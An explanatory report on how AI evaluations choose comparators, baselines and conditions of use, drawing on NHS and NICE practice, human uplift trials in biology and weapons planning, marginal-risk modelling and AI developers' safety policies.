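# Specifying baseline comparators and deployment conditions for AI system evaluations

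## What an evaluation compares, and under what conditions

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or study of what the system can do, how it behaves, or what happens when people use it. Developers run evaluations before they release a product, and governments, hospitals and companies run or commission them before they adopt one. The result is often a single number, such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly or the time it saves an office worker. This number means little without context. Completing 70% of a set of tasks is striking if skilled people complete 30%, but disappointing if they complete 90%. The score may also drop once the developer switches on the filters that customers will face. An evaluator therefore has to decide, and write down, what to compare the system with and under what conditions to test it.

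### Models, systems, capability and risk

A model is the trained network on its own, such as a language model that takes in text and produces more text. A system is a model plus whatever a developer has built around it. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool can all use the same model, but they will behave differently. The configuration is everything attached to the model during a test: the prompts (the instructions it receives), the scaffold (software that lets it take many steps, use tools and manage its memory), the tools, the computing budget and the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse some requests or filtering its inputs and outputs.

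*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety arguments from aviation and nuclear engineering do not carry over easily to AI, partly because engineers in those fields assess systems with well-specified boundaries. An AI system's behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks shift with further training, the scaffold and where people use it. The system's owner may not control when it changes, because many products run on another company's model, which that company can update without notice.

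Capability also differs from risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and treats capability as an imperfect proxy for it. A model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help a terrorist develop a toxin. Whether anyone comes to harm then depends on how many people want to do this, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared, none of which a test score measures. But capability is much easier to measure than risk, which helps explain why AI companies have mostly based their safety policies on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger extra protection.

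A similar gap appears when evaluators want to measure benefits. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the British government, covers whether, how far and why an AI project produced its intended results. It excludes scores on technical benchmarks, which it treats as a separate kind of useful evidence. *CIRCLE* (2026) sets out a six-stage procedure for connecting static benchmarks to what happens in deployment, from consultation with the people affected to monitoring after release.

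### Comparator, baseline and scope

The comparator is whatever the evaluator compares the system with, such as people without AI, another model, human performers, or an existing process. The baseline is the measured or estimated level of performance or risk under that comparator. If the comparator is nurses reading X-rays unaided, the baseline might be the share of fractures they miss. Usage varies, and Frontier Economics describes establishing a baseline as collecting information about the situation before a new system arrives, which in effect makes the old way of working the comparator.

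The deployment setting consists of the users, tasks, organisation and surroundings in which a system is or will be used. The scope is the full set of comparators, configurations, tasks, users and settings that an evaluation covers, and its conclusion holds only within that set. A scope is easier to define for a single-purpose product than for a general one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists what risk managers normally have to establish when setting the scope: the intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the operating conditions, the boundaries of the system and the people it could affect. According to the paper, methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, remain immature because what these systems can do depends on prompts, connected tools and the other software they feed into.

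### An evaluation question in five parts

Medical researchers state a clinical question in four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. European drug assessors also use this format. The same four parts work for AI evaluations, with the conditions of use added as a fifth.

1. Population: the people who use the system or whose cases it handles, and the tasks in question.
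2. Intervention: the system under test, down to the version of the model and its configuration.
3. Comparator: what those people would otherwise use or do.
4. Outcome: what the evaluator measures, and how they tell success from failure.
5. Conditions of use: the place, the time available, the supervision, and the other help within reach.

Configuration is one of the conditions of an evaluation. A developer who removes a filter has changed the system being tested, much as a doctor who doubles a dose has changed the treatment.

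England's National Health Service (NHS) already expects most of this from companies that sell it AI. *Generating the right evidence*, NHS England's guide for developers, advises them to write a PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome) statement as precisely as possible. The statement should describe the population, including variables that could affect results, such as age, ethnicity and severity of disease. It should also describe the intervention as clinicians will use it, the current standard of care and any rival technologies. Developers often spend too little time on these details at the start and later discover large gaps in their evidence.

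The guide is particularly useful on outcomes and versions. Suppose an implanted device that uses AI reduces the area of heart muscle that dies in a heart attack. That area is quick to measure, but patients care about heart failure, quality of life and survival, so the developer has to measure or model those outcomes. Companies also often submit studies of several versions of a product together, which makes the final version hard to judge. NHS England asks them to state which version each study used and how the versions differ.

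One example of the scheme is an assessment of software that looks for broken bones, by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies are effective and worth their cost. The scope in *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024) fills in all five parts because it has a separate entry for the healthcare setting.

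| Part | What NICE specified |
|---|---|
| Population | People who arrive at urgent care with a suspected fracture, with subgroups such as children and older people where evidence exists |
| Intervention | Any of five named products, as a decision aid before a radiologist reviews the image |
| Comparator | The urgent care clinician reading the X-ray without AI |
| Outcome | Diagnostic accuracy, reading time, missed fractures and recalls to hospital, through to quality of life, deaths and cost |
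| Conditions of use | Emergency department, urgent treatment centre or minor injuries unit |

The term "decision aid" matters because British radiation rules require a trained person to evaluate the image. None of these products may work alone, so scoring only the software would not answer the question. FRACT-AI, a study then in progress, was designed to score the software by itself and also to have readers from six clinical groups interpret 500 X-rays, first without the software and then with it. Only the difference between the readers' two rounds fits the comparator that NICE chose. Half the study's images contain a fracture, and the difference may not hold in the departments that clinical experts described to NICE, where staff are constantly interrupted, sometimes use poor screens, and have fewer colleagues at night.

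The comparator is also easy to confuse with the reference standard, which is used to judge which readings were correct. Here the reference standard is the report of a consultant radiologist or reporting radiographer. NICE's final guidance on the same products again lists the two separately. An evaluator who merged them would test whether the software matches a radiologist, but the hospital wants to know whether it helps the nurse or junior doctor who has to decide before a radiologist sees the image. The reference standard is also fallible, since radiologists miss fractures too.

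NICE's advice to developers distinguishes efficacy from relative effectiveness. Efficacy is whether a technology produces the expected result under ideal circumstances. Relative effectiveness is how much good it does compared with the current standard of care. Evidence for relative effectiveness has to come from conditions close to routine practice, with participants who resemble the eventual users and sites that resemble the wider health service. Much AI testing resembles an efficacy study, with a capable team, a clean set of tasks and no ordinary users. That is a reasonable place to start, but the results can go out of date quickly. NICE's *Planning for evidence generation* therefore advises developers to plan for evidence on the most recent version of a product.

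### Marginal risk

When the outcome is a harm, the comparison usually takes the form of a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the new system − risk under the comparator

Absolute risk is the total level of risk, with no baseline subtracted. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks. Subtracting a baseline changes little where AI creates the danger. If the harm cannot happen without the AI, the baseline risk is zero and marginal risk equals absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system as an exception because they have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

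For other dangers, the method is to break a scenario into parameters and first estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. An expert in the field reviews the result, and the analysts then estimate what language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes the same comparison for nine attack scenarios, including phishing, data theft and espionage. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and it compares this with a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference between those two worlds is likely to be much larger than the change any one new product causes, so readers need to know what is assumed about each. Developers disagree about which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare with human performance and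 others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

The absolute increase in a risk also differs from the ratio between the new risk and the old one. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. With invented totals of 100,000 heart attack deaths and 20 shark attack deaths, a 5% increase adds 5,000 deaths in the first case and one in the second, though the ratio is 1.05 in both. Ratios are useful when nobody knows how many attempts at a crime take place, because an analyst can still say that each attempt has become twice as likely to succeed. But "twice as likely" could describe a rise from 20% to 40% or from one in a million to two in a million.

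### A constructed example

In this invented example, a company wants to know how much its assistant helps untrained people with a difficult technical task that an attacker would also have to master. With the assistant's safeguards off, 40% of participants who use it succeed, compared with 20% of unaided people, 35% of people with web search, and 38% of people with last year's model. When the company turns the safeguards on, the assistant refuses some requests and its users' success rate falls to 25%.

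| Comparator | Baseline | Gain with safeguards off (40%) | Gain with safeguards on (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 20% | +20 points | +5 points |
| People with web search | 35% | +5 points | −10 points |
| People with last year's model | 38% | +2 points | −13 points |

With the safeguards off, the company could truthfully say that its assistant doubles people's success rate, that it adds 5 percentage points, or that it hardly differs from the previous product. All three claims describe uplift, the change in what people can do when they get access to an AI system, but they use different baselines. The assistant adds 20 points compared with having no other help. It adds 5 points compared with material that anyone can already look up, which is the usual comparison in uplift studies of weapons and cyberattacks according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial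 Intelligence* (2025). It adds 2 points compared with last year's release.

A negative result such as −10 points means that attackers do worse with the assistant than with web search, but it is not enough to support a company's claim that its product lowers the risk. That claim could be true inside a trial where the assistant group had no access to the web. Outside the trial, a person who meets a refusal can open a search engine, so the real effect on a determined attacker is probably close to zero. The interpretation therefore depends on the conditions of use, which here means what other help is within reach. It also depends on the configuration of last year's model, because the 38% figure applies to that model in one particular setup, which the example holds fixed.

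To calculate the marginal risk, the company also needs the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Suppose ten people try each year and each success does £1 million of damage. The assistant without safeguards then adds £2 million of expected damage a year compared with unaided people, and £200,000 compared with last year's model. Both figures assume that the number of attempts stays at ten, but an assistant that makes the task look easy could lead more people to try.

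A critic may object that unaided people are a poor comparator because almost everybody has web search. If the company has named its comparator, the critic can replace the 20% for unaided people with the 35% for people using web search, provided the second figure comes from similar people doing the same task, and get a gain of 5 points. Frontier Economics asks evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly whatever method they use, and to document exactly what business as usual consists of before the new system is introduced. If the company reports only "a gain of 5 points", it could have compared the assistant without safeguards against web search, or the assistant with safeguards against unaided people. The first comparison would measure what the unrestricted assistant adds to public information, and the second how much help still gets past the filters. Without either the comparator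 or the configuration, readers can't tell which of these the company measured, so the critic can't correct the figure.

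## Comparing with people who have no AI help

In the constructed example, 20% of unaided people and 35% of people with web search succeeded. Neither group had an AI system, so the company could report either figure as the result "without AI". The no-AI comparator consists of people, real or estimated, who do a task without help from modern AI, which currently means mostly large language models (LLMs) and products built on them. This definition doesn't specify what other resources those people may use, and the baseline depends heavily on them.

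### Three versions of "no AI"

The strictest version allows no tools, as in a closed-book exam. It suits questions about what someone has learned, but few others, because almost everyone can search the web.

Trials of dangerous skills usually allow web search and withhold AI, but evaluators must still decide whether participants may watch videos, post on forums or phone a friend who knows chemistry. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Some studies gave their control groups only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others let them consult human experts or use different software. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, and that people no longer call some older tools AI. Evaluators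 need a list of permitted and blocked tools to define this comparator.

An evaluator can also compare the system with the technology of an earlier year, such as 2023. This differs from taking AI away from people today, because a programmer who has worked with an AI assistant for two years may be slower without it than she was before she had one, and the web pages and forums she would use instead have also changed. Evaluators have to reconstruct this comparator from old records and expert estimates because they cannot run new trials under 2023 conditions.

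### How a human uplift trial works

A human uplift trial assigns people at random to work with or without an AI system and compares the two groups' results. If participants chose for themselves, the AI users might differ from the rest in skill or motivation, and the evaluator could not separate that difference from the effect of the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

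Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston through universities, social media and community events. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check for tampering.

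The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked every LLM tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging apps, which participants could have used to ask an expert. The AI group had all the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests. Because both groups had the web, the trial measured what AI adds to it and avoided the misleading negative gains of the constructed example.

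Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five laboratory tasks. They knew which group they were in, but the staff who scored their samples did not. The researchers registered the main outcome, completing a sequence of three core tasks, before the trial began.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large drop in success and a rise of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% for the control group and 40.4% for the AI group. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore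 weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They used it to estimate that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with LLMs as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but it does make a very large effect on such tasks look unlikely.

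Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. If the organisers had not allowed the control group to watch videos, that group would probably have done worse and the models would have looked more useful. Choosing "web search" as a comparator therefore also means deciding whether to allow YouTube, which could matter more than the choice of model.

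The kind of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology questions and coding problems at a computer, and the control group again had ordinary internet access. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. The two trials had very different results with nearly the same comparator, probably in part because this one tested computer-based tasks and the other tested laboratory work.

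### A small pilot and a study of attack plans

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how easily a control group can receive more help than its label suggests. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups of five. The AI group had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the control group could use only non-AI resources on the internet. Three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished a three-day task on the first attempt.

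A sample this small provides little information about the size of any effect. If exactly four of the ten people would have finished regardless of group, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. One more person in each group finished on a second attempt, bringing the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two.

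Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone could complete as much of the task as possible. This was sensible in a pilot meant mainly to learn how to run such a study. But the control group therefore had occasional expert advice as well as the web, and the authors accept that the group's success rate does not show what people can do with the web alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good test task is one that very few or no people in the control group can complete. If most of them succeed, AI has little room to improve on the baseline. But a task can also be too hard. In the Boston trial, very few people in either group completed the core sequence, and the trial could not distinguish the two groups. The ideal task is hard without AI and feasible with it, which is difficult to arrange before anyone knows how much the AI helps. Both teams recommend dividing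 a task into steps and scoring each one, which recovers some information from participants who never finish.

The largest of these studies tested planning on paper. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which non-experts played attackers and wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The paper counts 527 usable teams, though the group sizes in its results add up to 531. The control group had internet access through a traditional search engine, and the AI under test was a model its developer had not yet released.

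The study had three groups. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A control-only group planned without the model, and a treatment-only group planned with it from the start. The researchers could compare plans that people wrote with and without AI, and the crossover group's revised plans with its first drafts. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones had involved the model.

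Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then added safeguards for that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

The control group had a large effect on the conclusion. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of AI-assisted plans, depending on the domain, and all four domains exceeded the study's threshold for this measure. An evaluator using only this measure would have reported a problem in every domain. But in three of the four, people with a search engine wrote plans that were not materially worse than the AI-assisted plans by the study's standard.

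The comparison between first drafts and revisions has a weakness, because the control-only group did not come back for a second day and so nobody revised a plan without AI. People who get another four hours to work on a plan may well improve it whatever tools they have, but this comparison attributes all of that improvement to the model. Requiring uplift to appear in plans written from scratch as well offers some protection, because both groups had the same amount of time to write those. A cleaner design would bring a group back for a second day with only the search engine.

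### What spoils the comparison

All four studies depend on the control group staying away from AI. Contamination occurs when its members use AI anyway. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger worry here than in a drug trial, because people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anybody with a phone can open a chatbot. The AI group can also fail to use its AI. If AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, the effect of both problems is simple to work out:

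measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of control group using AI − share of AI group not using it)

If the true gain from AI is 20 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the measured gain falls to 15 points. If a quarter of the AI group also ignores its assistant, the measured gain falls to 10. This error makes a productivity product look worse, but in a study of weapons or cyberattacks it makes the model look safer, so a developer who wants to release the model has little incentive to look hard for cheating.

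In the Boston trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. By the formula above, that would reduce the measured gain by about 5% at most, and excluding those four people did not change the conclusions. But participants reported this in an exit survey, and some may not have admitted breaking the rules. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several remedies, including locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" at the end in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. These measures work best in short, closely supervised trials, which are the least like months of ordinary use.

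AI can reach the control group in less obvious ways. Search engines now put AI-written answers alongside their links, so a control group with unrestricted web search gets some AI help. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, but no firewall can remove every web page written with a chatbot. Control participants may also pick up ideas from friends in the AI group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends considering this kind of sharing when choosing the unit of randomisation. A trial in a school, for example, could assign whole classes to one condition or the other, because pupils in the same class talk to each other.

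The AI may change during a study. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If every participant gets the update at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result describes a product that changed over the study period. If some participants get one version and some another, the trial no longer tests a single treatment. In the Boston trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The result is about access to three companies' latest models that summer and cannot be attributed to any one of them. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the version. That makes the result easier to interpret, but users may already have abandoned the model being tested.

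Skill with AI is harder to control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, notes that the AI group in such studies often uses the system less than researchers expect. For instance, some participants don't know they can upload a photograph of their experiment and ask what went wrong. In the Boston trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, despite the training. People who used the models more did not do better on the one task where researchers could test this, so more use alone may not be enough.

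Most of the practitioners whom the *STREAM* team interviewed thought that participants in safety tests should have training or experience with AI. Training both groups, as Hong and colleagues did, stops the course itself from becoming a difference between them. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance their groups by previous experience with LLMs. Neither step settles which level of skill the trial ought to represent. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that people confuse two questions: how well people use AI for a task now, and how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A safety decision often turns on the second question, while a trial normally answers the first. (Whether results carry over to other users is a wider problem, and training only touches part of it.)

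Participants also know whether they have AI, because a chatbot is easy to tell apart from a search engine. People who think they were assigned the weaker tool may give up sooner. In the Boston trial, the control group became more convinced over time that LLMs would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that LLMs were helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that the control group had not stopped trying.

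The guidelines also propose a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. Among participants who attended almost every session in Boston, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at one of the tasks (p = 0.025). This was the only significant difference in task success that Hong and colleagues found, and it would not meet the proposed level.

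### Whether the control group still describes anybody

Researchers can reduce cheating with enough effort. Hong and colleagues needed a firewall, special laptops and a ban on private study to create a group of students without AI. But once most people use AI every day, a group that takes such measures to create may no longer resemble anyone outside the laboratory.

The case for dropping the no-AI baseline starts with the decisions that evaluations inform. A company about to release a model wants to know what the release will change, and the people who might misuse the model already have access to others. A manager choosing between two assistants doesn't need to know how staff would do with neither. Paskov and colleagues warn that outdated baselines lead to comparisons that no longer reflect realistic conditions. The study by Gupta and colleagues defines material uplift as an increase over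 what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools, and gives internet search, open literature and community forums as examples. Free chatbots are also publicly available, but the control group had only the search engine, so some of the radiological uplift may be help that people could already get from older models.

Keeping the no-AI group gives evaluators a fixed point for measuring total change. If they compare each model only with the one before, a long series of small increases can add up without any single study reporting a large one. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. The control group also shows how hard a task is without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected one of their tasks to be too hard for beginners because it seemed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the control group managed it with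 only the web, which matters for biosecurity regardless of AI's capabilities.

A baseline of people without AI can still shift over time. A web-search group in 2028 would be searching a different web from the one participants used in 2025, and its members would have had three more years with AI. To measure change since a particular year, a saved record of how people performed in that year is better than a new group of volunteers working without AI.

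A comparison with people who have no AI help can justify releasing a model more easily than it can justify holding one back. Suppose a trial large enough to detect a gain that matters finds that a new model adds almost nothing to web search. If existing AI models are at least as helpful as search alone, the new model can't add much to those either. A large gain over web search doesn't show that the new model adds much to existing models, because they might provide most of the same gain. The Boston trial was too small to detect a gain that matters.

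A no-AI group seems worth keeping for occasional studies of how much difference AI has made overall, but seems a poor choice as the only comparator for a release decision. A trial could add a group with existing models, but this would take considerable resources. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group over eight weeks, assuming that AI would roughly double the success rate. The difference between two generations of model would probably be smaller, so detecting it would require larger groups. Evaluators need to report which comparator they use, because many companies' capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI. *Principles and Guidelines* identifies this ambiguity as one reason to study human performance directly.

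### Estimating a baseline without a trial

A trial measures how often people succeed once they try. It can't measure how many people will try, and for ethical reasons it can't let anybody carry out a real attack. Quantitative risk models fill these gaps with estimates of a world without AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the calculation has four factors:

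annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts break down an attack's probability of success by step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the model, an attacker has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. With invented figures, three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25% give an overall rate of 5%. If 20 groups each make ten attempts a year and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm without AI is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $4.8 million a year. A trial of attackers' skill would detect only the change in the success rate.

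Much of the historical data behind the baseline covers roughly the two to three years before the study, which the analysts regard as a period before attackers widely adopted AI. They assume that any AI available to attackers in the baseline world would fail even the easiest of the benchmark tasks in the model. As support, they note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench in May 2024. But that is five of the 40 tasks, which suggests that AI was weak at the time but not useless. If some attackers did benefit, the historical rates already include a little of AI's effect, and the model will slightly underestimate how much AI has added.

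In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the same research group checked its expert reviewers by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved one person and one field, and a large falsehood is easier to spot than an honest estimate that is too high by a third.

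Historical rates are much less reliable when events are rare. Gupta and colleagues used the share of past plots that led to the actual use of an agent as the threshold for treating experts' estimates of success as a warning. About 55% of the 387 chemical plots in the database led to use, compared with three of the 42 radiological plots, or about 7%. One more radiological case would have raised that rate to almost 10%. Experts' average estimate of successful delivery was 11% for AI-assisted chemical plans, far below the chemical threshold but above the radiological one. For the radiological plans it was 23%, above the radiological threshold. Part of the contrast between the two domains on this measure therefore comes from the historical record, which includes only three cases of radiological use.

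Loss-of-control scenarios don't have even three past events to draw on. They involve AI by definition, so no pre-AI period can supply a rate and no control group can attempt the task without AI. The baseline is therefore zero, which doesn't indicate how likely the harm is with AI. The lack of past cases also removes a check on the other estimates. The cybersecurity expert could recognise false probabilities because he knew how real attacks had gone, but a reviewer of a loss-of-control model would have no comparable history to test the numbers against.

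## Comparing with AI models that already exist

Comparing a new model with existing ones shows the effect of its release more directly than comparing it with people who have no AI. But the evaluator has to decide which models to include, and a long series of these comparisons can miss a large rise in total risk.

### Four model comparators

The easiest comparator is the developer's own previous model, because the developer has both versions and can run the same tests on each in the same configuration. This comparison shows what the upgrade changed and can give early warning of a jump in a dangerous skill. However, it leaves out the rest of the market. If a competitor has already released a stronger model, even one that improves greatly on its predecessor may add nothing to what people can do.

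Buyers can use a comparison with a competitor's model to see which product does the job better. In a safety evaluation, the comparison indicates whether someone intent on misuse would gain anything by moving from the competitor's product to the new one. Developers usually reach a competitor's model only through its public service, so they can't always set it up as carefully as their own, and the competitor may change or withdraw it at any time.

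Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards. Because nobody can recall the copies, the best openly downloadable model is a fairly stable comparator. It indicates what a determined person could still do if every AI company switched off its service.

The last option is to compare the new model with all available models together. This comes closest to showing how much the new model would add to what people can already do, which is the main question in a release decision. It is also the hardest comparison to run. People can combine models, so a control group would need access to all of them and enough practice to use them well.

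The earlier example of an invented company shows how much the result depends on the comparator. With the assistant's safeguards off, 40% of its users succeeded, compared with 38% of people using last year's model. Suppose that 39% succeed with a competitor's model, 36% with the best downloadable model, and 42% with a free choice of all existing models plus web search. The assistant then beats its predecessor by 2 points, the competitor by 1 and the downloadable model by 4. The 2-point gap between its users and the free-choice group doesn't measure the effect of the release, because it compares people who have one tool with people who have many. A fair test gives both groups all existing models and web search, and gives one group the new assistant as well. If 43% of that group succeed, the release adds 1 point to the 42% who succeed without it.

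### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models available. By this definition, a developer's previous model serves as a post-AI baseline only if no available model enables more risk.

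A 2023 baseline still includes some AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, illustrates one of its thresholds with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. More importantly, a 2023 baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline changes with every model release.

Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which type of baseline they use. This gap is serious because one test result can support opposite decisions. In the constructed example, the assistant's gain is 5 points over web search, which stands in for a pre-AI baseline, and 1 point over everything already available. A company that had promised extra protection for any gain above 3 points would have to add that protection under the first baseline but could release the model as it is under the second.

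Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the same choice in a June 2025 report. It called the fixed baseline a "static historical standard" and used "marginal risk" only for comparisons with whatever is already possible, a narrower meaning than usual.

The Forum sees problems with both a fixed standard and a moving baseline. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors ignore it, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline can let risk rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep", and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the moving baseline with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries,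 which judge risk against predetermined criteria and a stable baseline.

A company can also mix the two types within one policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic in 2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's risk before safeguards. However, it could reconsider the safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. A model could therefore count as dangerous by the fixed standard and still be released with weaker protection because of a competitor's release.

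### What company policies allow

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, examined these provisions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The brief counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The brief was not formally peer reviewed, but it reprints the passages it relies on, so readers can check the count.

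The six vary a good deal. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including downloadable models. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might follow its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept the option to use lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

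Meta's February 2025 framework has the most demanding test for danger. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

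Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for comparing themselves with competitors. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. It broadened this exception in October 2024. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risks below acceptable levels, but said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

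Anthropic's policy no longer has that clause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, replaces the clause with a broader distinction between what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do and what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

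Version 3.4 does make commitments about competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay development until it has done so. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up. None of these commitments covers the case the old clause addressed, in which a competitor is as capable as Anthropic but less careful.

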